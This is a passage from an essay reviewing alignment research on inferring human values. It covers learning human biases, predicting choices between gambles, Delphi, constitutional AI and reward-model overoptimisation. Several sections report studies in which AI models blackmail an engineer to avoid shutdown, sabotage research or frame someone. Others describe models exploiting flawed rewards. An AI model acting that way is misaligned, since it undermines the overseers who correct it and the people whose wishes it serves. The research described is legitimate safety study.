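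People make systematic mistakes. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a graduate student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. Psychologists call this kind of underestimate the planning fallacy. An algorithm that assumes people's mistakes are random can't tell this student from one who wanted to finish late. An algorithm that assumes the wrong bias could do worse. If its designers had assumed hyperbolic discounting, the habit of overvaluing immediate rewards, it might conclude that the student enjoys writing through the night and delete the draft so that the student can do it again.

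A designer can respond by building in the right bias, or by letting a network learn from examples how people plan. Shah and colleagues tested the learning approach on simulated people moving around 14-by-14 grids in which seven squares carried rewards or penalties. They wrote six kinds of planner: one was optimal, two discounted the future hyperbolically, one looked only a few steps ahead, and two misjudged how often their moves would fail. Each also had a version that chose its moves with random error, for a total of twelve demonstrators.

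They then inferred the rewards behind the demonstrators' behaviour and measured how much of the best possible reward an ideal planner would collect by pursuing the inferred rewards. In one method, the network first learned how the demonstrator planned from 7,000 grids with known rewards. In another, it had no known rewards to learn from, so it began by imitating an optimal planner and then adjusted its estimates of the planner and the rewards together.

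| Treatment of the demonstrator | Average of all twelve | Optimal, no random error | Otherwise optimal, random error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network that assumes an optimal demonstrator | 67.0% | 87.3% | 8.5% |
| Network that assumes Boltzmann rationality | 79.7% | 73.9% | 90.7% |
| Network that learns from known rewards | 89.5% | 86.9% | 91.4% |
| Network that learns, starting from optimal | 86.4% | 88.5% | 91.3% |
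| The same without the optimal start | 2.6% | 2.6% | 2.6% |
| Exact calculation that assumes an optimal demonstrator | 71.9% | 98.1% | 8.7% |

A wrong assumption can make inferred rewards nearly useless. When the demonstrator made random errors and the network assumed perfection, the inferred rewards scored 8.5%, compared with 90.7% under the correct assumption. Learning was safer on average, but it hardly improved on the correct assumption in this case. It also depended on starting from the assumption that people plan roughly well. Without that assumption, the network recovered almost nothing, because behaviour alone does not determine values, as Armstrong and Mindermann proved in 2018.

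Shah and colleagues concluded that the benefit of learning a person's biases was "dwarfed" by the inaccuracy of using a neural network to plan. That conclusion rests on the optimal demonstrator, for which exact calculation reached 98.1%. Averaged over all twelve demonstrators, exact calculation did worse than both learning methods. It did well on every demonstrator without random error, including those with systematic biases, probably because a demonstrator who ends up on the best square reveals which square is best, whatever route they took. The results might be quite different in a task where people's biases led them to the wrong place.

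Systematic errors can even help an observer infer what a person wants. *Human irrationality* (2021) illustrates this with a person near a dangerous hole who might want either of two rewards. A rational person walks away from the hole whichever reward they prefer, so the observer learns nothing. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the larger reward, so the observer can see which one that is. But the observer has to know that the person is an optimist.

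The grid experiments used no real people, and the networks were small even for 2019. Shah and colleagues expected better learned planners to make the data-driven approach practical, but argued that agents would need some of both approaches for the foreseeable future. Their study can't show how the balance changes with scale because it kept the number of demonstrations fixed, but psychologists have the data to study this.

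### Predicting how people gamble

Most of the evidence concerns choices between gambles. Consider a coin toss that wins or loses $100, against a certain $0. Both are worth nothing on average, and most people take the certain $0. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's prospect theory of 1979 explains such choices by replacing each payoff x with a subjective value v(x) and each probability p with a weight π(p), and adding up the products:

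V = Σ π(pᵢ) v(xᵢ)

People can give losses more weight than gains, and small chances more weight than they should. A later theory, BEAST (Best Estimate and Sampling Tools), adds a person's estimate of the average payoff to the results of imagined samples of the outcomes. The sampling allows for four tendencies, including expecting the worst and trying to avoid immediate regret.

In *Cognitive Model Priors for Predicting Human Decisions*, Bourgin, Peterson and colleagues (2019) generated about 100,000 pairs of gambles and used BEAST, a psychological model of choice, to predict what share of people would choose each gamble. They trained a neural network on those predictions, then fine-tuned it on real choices. On a contest dataset with only a few hundred data points, this network predicted the share of people choosing a gamble with a root-mean-square error of about 7 percentage points, compared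 with about 10 for BEAST alone and about 27 for an ordinary network trained without BEAST.

The team then paid people online to make choices on 13,006 problems, by far the largest collection of its kind at the time. They held back a fifth of the problems for testing and trained networks on growing shares of the rest, with and without the theory.

| Share of training data | Choice problems, roughly | Fall in mean squared error from starting with the theory |
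|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 0.023 |
| 25% | 2,600 | 0.0009 |
| 50% | 5,200 | 0.0003 |
| 75% | 7,800 | 0.0002 |
| 100% | 10,400 | 0.00002 |

With 1% of the data, the theory cut the error by more than half, from 0.039 to 0.016. With all the data, the two networks had almost the same error, 0.00945 with the theory and 0.00947 without, though the one with the theory trained faster. This is a clear example of Sutton's pattern, in which built-in knowledge helps at first and then becomes redundant. In his account such knowledge also hinders later progress, but here it did not, because fine-tuning could overwrite it.

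*Predicting human decisions with behavioral theories and machine learning* (Plonsky, Apel and colleagues, 2019) reports a contest from the same period with little training data. Competitors had 210 choice problems to train on and 60 new ones to predict, and twenty teams submitted models. The winner fed the predictions of BEAST, a psychological model, and 13 features based on its ideas into a learning algorithm. The runner-up, a purely psychological model, did about as well, and the only entry with no psychological theory came sixteenth. To predict the next person's choice as accurately as the winner, a researcher would first have to watch about 24 other people face the same problem. Matching the theory-free entry would take about 15.

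It also mattered which theory the competitors used. When the organisers fitted several theories to the simplest choices, without feedback, the mean squared error of BEAST, which was built for prediction, was about half that of the best version of prospect theory, the more famous theory that contributed to Kahneman's Nobel Prize. Adding a learning algorithm improved every theory they tried, and made some poor ones much better, but combinations built on better theories still predicted more accurately, and BEAST was a better starting point than prospect theory.

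Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues (2021), in *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making*, used 9,831 problems to test which parts of the theories were worth keeping. They trained a series of networks, each with fewer restrictions than the last. The most restricted network could learn the shape of the value function but had to multiply each payoff's subjective value by its true probability, as in classical economics. It agreed with the majority of people on 81.41% of problems. A network that could also learn how people distort probabilities, as in prospect theory, reached 82.33%, and one with no restrictions reached 84.81%.

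These gaps are small, but they show where the theories went wrong. The largest gain came from letting the value of one gamble depend on what the other offered. Classical theories rule this out, and so does the standard reward model, which scores each clip or answer separately and then compares the scores. In a reward model, someone who prefers A to B and B to C must also, on balance, prefer A to C. People's choices between gambles don't always fit such a model. The same may not be true of their choices between a chatbot's answers, but if it is, developers have built a false assumption about psychology into the general method, and more compute will not correct it.

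Peterson and colleagues then reintroduced some theory by building a network with two value functions and two probability functions and letting it learn which to use for each problem. It reached 84.15%, nearly as good as the unrestricted network, and needed less data. One of the learned value functions showed loss aversion, much as Kahneman and Tversky had described it, and the other treated gains and losses alike. The researchers took this as evidence that older theories were simple partly because so little data was available.

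Since then the case for theory has grown stronger. In a later abstract, Plonsky and colleagues said that the hybrid that won their contest also outperformed deep learning models on large datasets. The journal version, *Predicting human decisions with behavioural theories and machine learning* (2025), argues that anchoring predictions in behavioural theory can help even when data are plentiful and the theory does poorly by itself. *Predicting Human Choice Between Textually Described Lotteries* (2025) extends the approach to gambles described in words, and pretrains models on 20,000 choices labelled by BEAST. These findings seem at odds with the table above, in which the advantage of theory nearly disappears. They need not contradict it, because the learning algorithms and the ways of supplying the theory differ, but a researcher who had read only the 2019 experiment would have given up on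 theory too early.

*Modelling dataset bias in machine-learned theories of economic decision-making* examines the risk that a theory learned from a large dataset reflects that dataset's peculiarities rather than how people decide in general.

### Centaur

All of these models predict only choices between gambles. In *Centaur*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) tried to cover human behaviour much more widely. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1, Meta's 70-billion-parameter language model, on more than 10 million choices from 160 psychological experiments, all rewritten as ordinary text. The experiments cover memory, learning and planning as well as gambling.

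The published version, *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025), reports that Centaur predicted behaviour better than existing cognitive models for people whose data were not used in its training. Its predictions also generalised to new cover stories, altered versions of the experiments and new kinds of task. After fine-tuning, its internal activity matched measurements of human brain activity more closely. Smaller models and models without the fine-tuning captured behaviour less consistently.

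Centaur is the nearest thing in psychology to the kind of breakthrough Sutton describes. One large general model replaced a collection of specialised theories, and its designers wrote none of those theories into it. But they did rely on human knowledge in the training data, both in the text Meta had used for Llama and in decades of experiments that psychologists had designed to expose particular habits of mind. Some researchers have worked on both approaches. Joshua Peterson and Thomas Griffiths helped to put BEAST into neural networks and also co-wrote the Centaur paper.

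*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) accepts that Centaur performs remarkably well, but raises theoretical concerns about it. Centaur's designers present it as a candidate for a unified theory of cognition, and according to the paper, they treat its success at reproducing behaviour as a sign that it shares something with the mechanisms of the human mind. That inference needs separate evidence, because a model can predict the student's missed deadline from thousands of similar cases without containing anything like the student's overconfidence.

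### When theory adds to data

Human data overtook theory in these experiments. Sutton's argument rests on the falling price of computation, and human choices don't get cheaper at the same rate. The 13,006 gambles needed more than ten thousand participants, at 75 cents each plus a bonus. That was affordable because anybody can choose between gambles in a few seconds. Many of the judgements that alignment needs, such as whether an AI's medical advice was sound or its research honest, are scarcer and might each take an expert hours. Developers with a few hundred such judgements would be in the situation shown at the top of the table, where the theory removed more than half the error.

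The studies support two ways that compute can reduce this problem. Pretraining on human text gave Centaur a good deal of general knowledge about people before it was trained on any experiments. AI evaluators can produce millions of judgements, but these can only reflect what the evaluators have learned about human preferences, including mistakes.

Psychological theory worked best when data could correct it. Bourgin's network started from BEAST, a psychological model of choice, and then moved away from it, while Peterson's mixture could choose between theories. In Shah's grids, fixed assumptions gave results ranging from 7% to 98.9%, depending on whether they suited the demonstrator. It therefore seems worth starting from an imported model of human error, but dangerous to keep that model fixed.

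The gambling studies scored models on how well they predicted people's choices. None measured whether a model could identify which choices were mistakes, which a system meant to help people has to do. A larger Centaur might predict the graduate student's missed deadline very accurately, but its designers would still have to decide whether to treat missing it as something the student wanted.

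## Moral principles in coded rules, written constitutions and training data

Judging whether a student's missed deadline was a mistake requires a view of what is good for the student, a question moral philosophers have long debated. Alignment researchers have imported their work as program code, as written principles that a trained model applies, and as training text. Coded rules have done about as badly as Sutton would predict. Written principles and training text have done much better, mostly because the model learns what programmers used to code by hand.

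### Ethics as program code

Early researchers in machine ethics took a moral theory, wrote it out as rules and had a program apply them. In the mid-2000s the computer scientist Michael Anderson and the philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson built MedEthEx, which advised only on whether a health worker should accept a patient's refusal of treatment or try again to change the patient's mind. Its theory was a set of duties from medical ethics, such as respecting patients' autonomy and preventing harm. It weighed these using a rule derived from cases that ethicists had already judged, but it could only handle a case that somebody had described in terms of the duties.

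A faster computer would not have widened its scope. For each new kind of dilemma, people must list the duties involved, define what violates them and decide what happens when they conflict. Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, give the example of lying to protect a loved one's feelings, where the norm against lying conflicts with the norm against hurting people one loves. They compare coded ethics to older AI that tried to write the rules of intelligence in logic and could not handle the variety of the real world. They were promoting a rival approach, but the comparison is fair. Hand-coded ethics puts human knowledge into the solution itself, and Sutton's history counts most heavily against methods that do this.

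### Delphi

Delphi, which the Allen Institute for AI released in October 2021, learned from examples instead of coded rules. *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2021) described it as a model of how people judge everyday situations. The researchers started with an 11-billion-parameter language model that already had extra training in common-sense questions, and trained it on 1.7 million moral judgements by crowdworkers. Delphi labels "helping a friend" as good and "helping a friend spread fake news" as bad, although no programmer wrote a rule about friends or news.

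On judgements held back from training, Delphi agreed with the crowdworkers 92.8% of the time. It reached 86.9% with only 0.1% of the training examples, and its accuracy kept rising as the team added more. The 11-billion-parameter network also did better than a smaller one.

General language models did worse on the same test. GPT-3 scored 60.2%, or 82.8% when its prompt included examples, and GPT-4 scored 79.5% without examples. Jiang and colleagues concluded that scale and general alignment training do not give a model the full ability to predict moral judgements. That conclusion seems too strong, because Delphi had trained on judgements from the same datasets as the test and so had learned the format and the habits of the people who wrote the answers. GPT-4 had no such help and still scored 19 points higher than GPT-3 did without examples. The comparison did not include later models, which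 might have closed the gap.

Delphi also learned its crowdworkers' biases. Most of them were educated white Americans, and Delphi called eating with the left hand in India normal, although people there consider it unclean. To measure social bias, the team combined 38 rights from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights with 213 kinds of people, in sentences such as "poor people have the right to own property". Delphi rejected 1.3% of the 8,094 sentences, most often for poor and homeless people and people from regions in conflict. When the team changed "have" to "should have", Delphi rejected only 0.2%. Some of the apparent bias therefore accurately reflected the fact that poor people often can't exercise their rights.

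Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality* recounts that visitors to the website soon got Delphi to make racist, sexist and pro-genocidal statements, and that the institute added a disclaimer within days. Delphi could also give wrong answers to questions that no person would find difficult, such as whether genocide is acceptable if it creates jobs.

The team tried two corrections. For the first, they took 78,131 queries from the public website, many of them about race, gender and other identities, and paid people to correct Delphi's answers. A model trained on these as well rejected 0.7% of the human-rights sentences instead of 1.3%. The second correction brought back hand-written ethics, in the form of ten rules from the philosopher Bernard Gert's theory of common morality, such as "do not kill" and "do not cause pain". It works in four steps:

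1. A language model paraphrases the situation, and a rule-based parser splits it into parts, so that "shooting a bear to save your child" yields "shooting a bear" and "save your child".
2. Delphi judges the whole, the paraphrases and each part, while the ten rules give verdicts of their own, based on another model's guesses about likely consequences such as pain or death.
3. The program links any verdicts that contradict each other.
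4. It finds the most consistent set of verdicts, discards the rest and reads off a final judgement.

This hybrid was 3.7% more accurate than Delphi on morally charged queries that visitors had used to provoke errors, where crowd judgements were scarce, and 2.0% less accurate on ordinary situations, where they were plentiful. Similarly, a theory of gambling helped most when there were few choices to learn from. Gert's rules could also cover far more situations than MedEthEx did because trained models described each case in the rules' terms. Nobody has tested this proof of concept with a stronger base model, which might need the rules less.

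Jiang and colleagues presented Delphi as a descriptive model of what people judge, not of what is right. *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021) raised a different objection, that a system that gives moral judgements creates and reinforces norms whatever its designers intend. The Delphi team has since said that it does not necessarily endorse the judgements in its data and that Delphi isn't ready to guide anybody's decisions. The dispute matters for premise 3. Agreement with crowdworkers is a definite target, so more data and compute could raise Delphi's score, but a higher score would not show that the crowdworkers were right.

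### Principles in prose

Prose principles fall between Gert's rules and the crowd's examples. People write the principles, sometimes with philosophers' help, but a trained model determines how they apply.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first version of this method in 2022 as constitutional AI. Its researchers wrote a constitution, a short list of principles in plain English. In the first stage, a model answered provocative prompts, criticised its answers using a principle from the list, and rewrote them. The researchers then fine-tuned it on the rewritten answers. In the second stage, a model compared pairs of answers and chose the one that fitted a principle better. These choices replaced human judgements of harmfulness in training the preference model, while people still judged helpfulness. The company could therefore use a few sentences of human writing to produce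 as many comparisons as its compute allowed.

In January 2026 Anthropic published a very different and much longer constitution, with the philosopher Amanda Askell as its lead writer. It contains a few absolute prohibitions but mostly explains to Claude why Anthropic wants it to behave in certain ways, and relies on Claude's judgement for the rest. OpenAI's Model Spec, the corresponding document for its models, leans more towards explicit rules.

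Principles written in prose can still conflict, as coded ones did. Anthropic reported a stress test in which researchers gave models from four companies more than 300,000 queries involving trade-offs between values. They found thousands of cases in which the written specifications contradicted themselves or were ambiguous. A coded rule system stops or gives an absurd answer in such cases. A language model resolves the conflict somehow, which makes prose far more usable than code. But each company's models had their own pattern of priorities, and some of those priorities must come from training rather than from the writers' decisions.

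### Whether explanations generalise better than rules

Until recently, companies chose between rules and explanations on philosophical grounds. Two groups at Anthropic have now studied this choice in experiments where an AI agent can do something unethical to protect itself or its goals. In one scenario, the model learns from company emails that an engineer plans to shut it down and that he is having an affair, which it could use to blackmail him.

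In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) first fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which an assistant faced similar temptations and did not give in. They then generated transcripts again with extra instructions, such as to think carefully about an AI's role and to oppose deception, and removed the instructions before training. The assistant did the right thing in both sets but talked more about its reasons in the second. Finally, they wrote a much smaller dataset in which a user faces the dilemma and the assistant only gives advice, and another Claude model rewrote each piece of advice to fit the relevant part of the constitution. The rates below are averages over three tests: blackmail, sabotaging research, and framing someone for a crime.

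| Training data | Unethical choices |
|---|---|
| No extra training | 22% |
| Assistant resists temptation, 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Assistant resists and gives ethical reasons, similar size | 3% |
| The same, 85 million tokens | 1% |
| Advice to users with dilemmas, 3 million tokens | about 1% |
| Advice without the final rewriting | 19% |

(A token is a piece of text, usually a word or part of one.)

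Examples of good behaviour did surprisingly little by themselves. The advice data is more impressive, because its conversations look nothing like the tests and it needed only about a twenty-eighth as much text. It's less clear that the reasons caused the improvement, because the rewriting step, which made nearly all the difference, could have improved the answers in other ways too.

The researchers also warn against training on near-copies of a test. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained this way, almost never chose blackmail, but it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations unlike the training data. In *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter account of the same work, Anthropic says the results fit a hypothesis from its discussion of the constitution, that teaching principles can work better than demonstrations alone. Combining principles with demonstrations worked best.

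Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) compared explanations with rules more directly in *Model Spec Midtraining*. Between pretraining and fine-tuning, they added a stage that trains a model on synthetic documents about its specification. They then fine-tuned two copies of a small model on identical conversations in which the assistant preferred cream cheese to Brie. One copy had first been trained on a specification that explained such preferences by affordability, and the other on one that explained them by a liking for American things. After fine-tuning, the first copy preferred cheaper art and transport, while the second took more pro-American political positions. Because the conversations were identical, the explanations determined what the models learned from them.

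Li and colleagues then wrote three specifications around the same five rules. The first had only the rules, the second explained the values behind each rule, and the third added many subrules, making it as long as the second. Explanations and subrules both reduced unethical choices compared with the bare rules, but explanations were better at preventing a model from twisting its own safety policy to justify doing harm. Qwen2.5, a 32-billion-parameter model from Alibaba, did this in 20% of cases with the bare rules, 12% with subrules and 2% with explanations. For the newer Qwen3, the figures were 6%, 2% and 0%. Explained values therefore generalised better than unexplained rules, but a longer list of rules achieved much of the same improvement.

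The team also wrote a specification to help a model accept its own replacement, drawing partly on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. With the reading stage added, unethical choices fell from 68% to 5% in Qwen2.5 and from 54% to 7% in Qwen3. Fine-tuning on conversations with written-out reasoning, modelled on a stage of OpenAI's deliberative alignment, gave 48% and 14%. The result most relevant to Sutton's claim came when the researchers kept the documents fixed at 41 million tokens and increased the fine-tuning data from 1,250 to 80,000 examples. Without the documents, Qwen3 needed about ten times as many examples with reasoning to do as well, but at the largest sizes the version without documents caught up.

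This looks like the gambling experiments, but it may be an artefact of the test, because both versions of Qwen3 were already close to zero, which left little to measure. Li and colleagues say that only harder tests can settle the question. They also ran each model size only once.

### Dearnaley's proposal

Kutasov and Li both adjusted models that had already learned from the web. In *A Bitter Lesson Approach to Aligning AGI and ASI* (2024), Roger Dearnaley proposed changing the data a model first learns from. He argued that post-training can make bad behaviour rare but can't remove it, citing a proof that a suitable prompt can bring back any behaviour a model is still capable of. More post-training only makes the necessary prompt longer.

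His simplest version replaces the whole training set with synthetic text in which every character, real or fictional, pursues the one goal the developers want the model to have. A model trained on nothing else would not have learned to imitate anyone with a different goal, and it would need no post-training. He thinks anybody proposing something more complicated should probably have an argument for why this won't work or won't be enough.

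He then makes such an argument himself. He wants the model's goal to be the collective well-being of all humanity, which real people do not reliably pursue. A training set in which everybody pursued it could contain no realistic people, so the model would not understand the people it was supposed to help. When it met them, it might reject them as impostors or try to change their nature.

So he adds what he considers the minimum of complexity. The synthetic text now contains people as they are and AIs that always act from the right motive, with markers showing where an AI's words begin and end. Whenever a person behaves selfishly, an AI narrator comments on what was wrong. When the model is in use, the software starts it inside an AI passage and stops it if it produces the closing marker. An AI can still quote people, but the quotations have their own markers. The model can therefore predict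 human behaviour without ever acting as a person.

Dearnaley estimated that a model on the verge of human-level ability would need about a quadrillion tokens of training data, the equivalent of ten billion books. Paying people to write that much text would cost around $100 trillion. At 2024 prices, AI systems could write and check it for about $40 billion, compared with perhaps $100 billion for the training run itself.

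The argument about the burden of proof is weaker than it sounds. Sutton's general methods beat their rivals at chess and speech recognition, but nobody has tested Dearnaley's method against any rival at scale. Dearnaley also concedes that safety engineers usually prefer to combine several protections, and that his method could be one of them. The method also has more built-in knowledge than its name suggests. He chose a single goal over a list of duties because he finds it conceptually simpler, and he accepts that an AI with this goal would lie or use force when that served humanity overall. The method would use compute to spread this moral theory across a quadrillion tokens, so a developer who disagreed with it would have to generate a different training set.

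### Pretraining on documents about good AI

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) have since tested a related but much cheaper method in *Alignment Pretraining*. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 500 billion tokens of web text, followed by 50 billion tokens of better material. One model received the ordinary text. For another, they filtered out most discussion of AI, which affected about 9% of the pretraining documents. Two more received the ordinary text plus synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, which showed AIs in high-stakes situations behaving badly for one model and well for the other. These documents included news articles, research papers and science fiction.

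The test had 4,174 questions, each describing a situation and offering a good and a bad action. The synthetic documents covered the situations in one group of questions but not the other, so results on the second group show whether the effect carried over.

| Pretraining text | Bad choices, situations in the documents | Bad choices, other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI filtered out | 31% | 22% |
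| With documents about badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
| With documents about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples worked much better than removing bad ones. The good documents often showed an AI considering a harmful action and deciding against it. A model that never reads about AI can't learn this. The result somewhat supports Dearnaley's second version, in which the model sees bad behaviour with a comment attached, over his first.

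The effect persisted after post-training. When instructed to be helpful, harmless and honest, the ordinary model made bad choices 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained on good documents. Adding the documents late also worked. Without that instruction, post-trained models made bad choices 13.2% of the time if the documents had been included throughout pretraining, and 15.2% if about a tenth as many had been included in the last 1% of training. Adding them late could save computing time, since each full training run took about 20,000 hours on an Nvidia H100 chip. Training on the documents lowered average scores on seven tests of general ability by two to four percentage points.

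*Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) gives a reason to expect the effects of pretraining to last through post-training. Post-training can correct only the unwanted behaviour that appears in the situations it covers. If a model has learned from its pretraining data that AI assistants behave badly under certain rare conditions, it may still act like a good assistant throughout post-training, in which case nothing will correct that expectation.

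Kutasov and colleagues found signs of this in Claude. Sonnet 4 behaved worse in one of their tests when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, as if it fell back on training data about AIs in general. They trained Claude models on synthetic documents about the constitution and on stories about admirable AIs, none of them about blackmail. In the largest version, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. Some stories showed AIs with good psychological habits, such as staying calm in difficult conversations, though the researchers aren't sure this theme was necessary. In a smaller model, the improvement persisted through reinforcement learning.

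These methods scale with compute in that AI systems, which wrote nearly all the text, can generate more of it. Tice's group generated about 15 million documents. But neither group has shown that the effect holds as models grow. Tice and colleagues used a small model, one training run per condition and questions with two possible answers. Their post-training left out the reinforcement learning and reasoning methods that the leading companies now use. The documents also failed to prevent emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on narrowly harmful examples behaves badly in general.

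Tice and colleagues treat the choice of values as outside the scope of their work, but their method still required one. Claude Opus 4.5, another company's model, wrote the questions from blog posts, podcasts and textbook chapters on AI safety and specified which answers counted as good. The new models learned to meet that standard.

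## Whether computation can supply the objective

Tice and colleagues took their standard of good behaviour from a model that another company had trained, and that company first had to decide what good behaviour was. Sutton's examples did not have this difficulty, because each came with a measure of success, such as the rules of chess or the transcript of a recording, that a computer could apply millions of times with very little computation.

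Alignment has only proxies for what people want. This is the main objection to premise 3, the claim that alignment resembles capabilities research in the respects that matter. If nobody can write down the right score, more compute may not help and could do damage.

### Optimising against a stand-in

The damage follows a fairly regular pattern, which Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured at OpenAI in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Collecting enough human judgements would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead and treated its score as the true quality of an answer. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on about 90,000 comparisons that this model had labelled. They then optimised a language model against one of the smaller reward models and recorded how the large one scored the results.

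The simplest way to do this is best-of-n sampling. The language model writes n answers to a prompt, and the software keeps the one that the small reward model scores highest. A larger n means harder optimisation and takes more compute. Gao and colleagues measured the amount of optimisation by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which expresses how far the resulting distribution of answers has moved from the starting model's. For best-of-n sampling it equals ln n − (n − 1)/n. If d is the square root of this divergence, the true reward is

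R(d) = d(a − bd)

Here a and b are constants that depend on the reward model, and the starting model's reward is set to zero. At first bd is small compared with a, so the reward rises almost in proportion to d. It peaks at a²/(4b) when d = a/(2b) and returns to zero at d = a/b. The table uses a = 1 and b = 0.25, values chosen to make the arithmetic easy rather than taken from the experiments.

| d | Divergence | Answers per prompt (n), roughly | True reward |
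|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 6 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 4 | 147 | 1 |
| 3 | 9 | 22,000 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 16 | 24 million | 0 |

A developer who went from 147 answers per prompt to 24 million would use about 160,000 times as much compute and lose everything that optimisation had gained. With more than 24 million, the answers would be worse than the starting model's. The small reward model's score would keep rising, so a developer who watched only that score would think the answers were still improving.

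Gao and colleagues settled on the formula after experiments with n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results for n up to 60,000. With reinforcement learning instead of best-of-n sampling, the term bd becomes b log d, and the true reward again rises and then falls.

Random error in the reward model can't explain the fall. If its score were the true score plus independent noise of the kinds Gao and colleagues considered, picking the highest-scoring answer would partly select for luck. The true gain would then be smaller than the score suggested, but it would never become a loss. The researchers think the loss comes mainly from answers unlike any in the reward model's training data. For example, longer answers may be better in that data, so the reward model learns to favour length. Optimisation then produces answers far longer than people want, which the researchers had seen happen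 in other experiments.

### What larger reward models and more judgements change

Larger reward models have a smaller b. In reinforcement learning, b fell smoothly as the reward model grew, while a hardly changed. Suppose a larger reward model cut b in the example from 0.25 to 0.125. The peak would move from d = 2 to d = 4, and its height would double. So a developer can get a better result by using more compute for the reward model and optimising further against it, as one would expect from the bitter lesson.

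That result is limited because the experiment used another reward model as its standard of truth. It shows that a small network copies a bigger one better as the small one grows, but not how well the bigger one matches what people want, which Gao and colleagues call the main limitation of their work. People may choose an answer that only appears to be what they intended, as the raters did when the robot put its hand in front of an object and seemed to hold it.

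Compute was also a poor substitute for judgements. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Training for four passes over the same comparisons instead of one made no difference to the true reward, while one pass over four times as many comparisons improved it substantially. Enlarging the language model being optimised from 1.2 to 6 billion parameters did not change the amount of overoptimisation, though the experiments covered only those two sizes.

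Developers can also pause training at intervals to retrain the reward model on fresh judgements. Under some simplifying assumptions, Gao and colleagues calculated that k rounds of this add b × d × log k to the true reward in reinforcement learning, so each doubling of the number of rounds adds the same amount. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) similarly reports that retraining slows overoptimisation but each further round gains less.

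Removing the separate reward model doesn't prevent overoptimization. Some newer methods adjust the language model directly from people's comparisons, and *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for overoptimization in reinforcement learning fits these methods too, using GPT-4's judgments as a proxy for true quality.

Gao and colleagues found no neat rule for the effect of more comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, have now proposed one. If M is the number of comparisons and K the divergence that the developer allows, the best achievable gain grows roughly as

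√min(log M, K)

Suppose that the true quality of every possible answer is an independent draw from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers and provide no information about the rest. So a system can do no better than pick the best of those 2M, which lies only about σ√(2 log 2M) above the average. This limit applies to every method, however much compute it uses. To double the gain, log M has to quadruple, so a developer with 1,000 comparisons would need about 1,000⁴, or a trillion.

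The researchers tested the rule with a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the judge, smaller reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. A curve based on √log M explained 95% to 99% of the variation in the peak reward. A curve based on log M fitted nearly as well, and for the smallest reward model the tests could not distinguish the two. Curves based on M or √M fitted far worse. Random errors in a third of the judgements left the overall shape unchanged.

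The independence assumption is severe, because it means that judging one answer teaches a system nothing about similar answers, whereas neural networks are useful because they learn from similar cases. The close fit suggests that this matters less than one might think, at least for small reward models trained to copy a large one. If the rule holds in practice, a developer should increase K only in step with log M. A developer whose compute grows tenfold while the supply of judgements stays the same should therefore optimise no harder than before. Spending the extra compute on AI evaluators would supply more judgements, but these would only be the evaluators' own.

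### Larger models under a crude reward

More capable models might also exploit a bad reward less often, because they are better at the task itself. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on four sizes of Qwen3-VL, a model that handles images as well as text. Given an image and a question, the model had to answer if the question was harmless and refuse if it was risky. The study used three rewards. The first scored the answer's format and strongly favoured refusal, the second added points for matching keywords in a reference answer, and the third also checked for words about what was in the image. A much larger model judged which answers earned reward by exploiting the reward's flaws.

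| Reward | 2 billion parameters | 4 billion | 8 billion | 32 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Format and refusal | 42.6% | 33.2% | 19.1% | 18.3% |
| With a reference answer | 25.5% | 16.6% | 14.5% | 11.9% |
| With a keyword check on the image | 27.7% | 20.0% | 17.2% | 14.1% |

Under the crudest reward, going from 2 to 32 billion parameters cut exploitation by 24 percentage points, more than the 17 points from adding reference answers at the smallest size. But almost all of the gain from scale came by 8 billion parameters. At 32 billion, 54.9% of answers were still worse than those the same model gave before reinforcement learning. Adding reference answers reduced this to 26.4%.

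The keyword check on the image made things worse at every size, because a model can earn the points by naming objects without using the image. When Yao and colleagues instead had a vision model check the evidence, in a task about charts, exploitation fell from 10.0% to 8.5%. They conclude that the checker's reliability matters more than how much information it uses. That seems plausible, but the comparison can't prove it because the task changed along with the checker. All the models, including the judge, came from one family, and humans did not check the judge's verdicts on a large scale.

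These rewards are the kind of hand-written formula that learned reward models replaced, so the results partly support Sutton. The results also show how far a larger model can go wrong under a bad objective, and people supplied the better objective.

### Why behaviour cannot separate values from mistakes

In all these experiments the true reward was the output of a larger model. People's true reward is not recorded anywhere, so an AI has to infer what they want from what they do. Armstrong and Mindermann proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018) that this is impossible without extra assumptions, even with unlimited data.

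One model describes a person as a reward function, which measures how much the person values each action in each situation, and a planner, which turns that reward function into behaviour. The planner contains all the person's skill, biases and errors. An observer sees only the behaviour, and many different pairs of reward function and planner produce exactly the same behaviour.

Suppose Mira eats salad at lunch and crisps late at night, every day. Most people would say that she wants to be healthy and has less self-control when she is tired. But at least five explanations fit:

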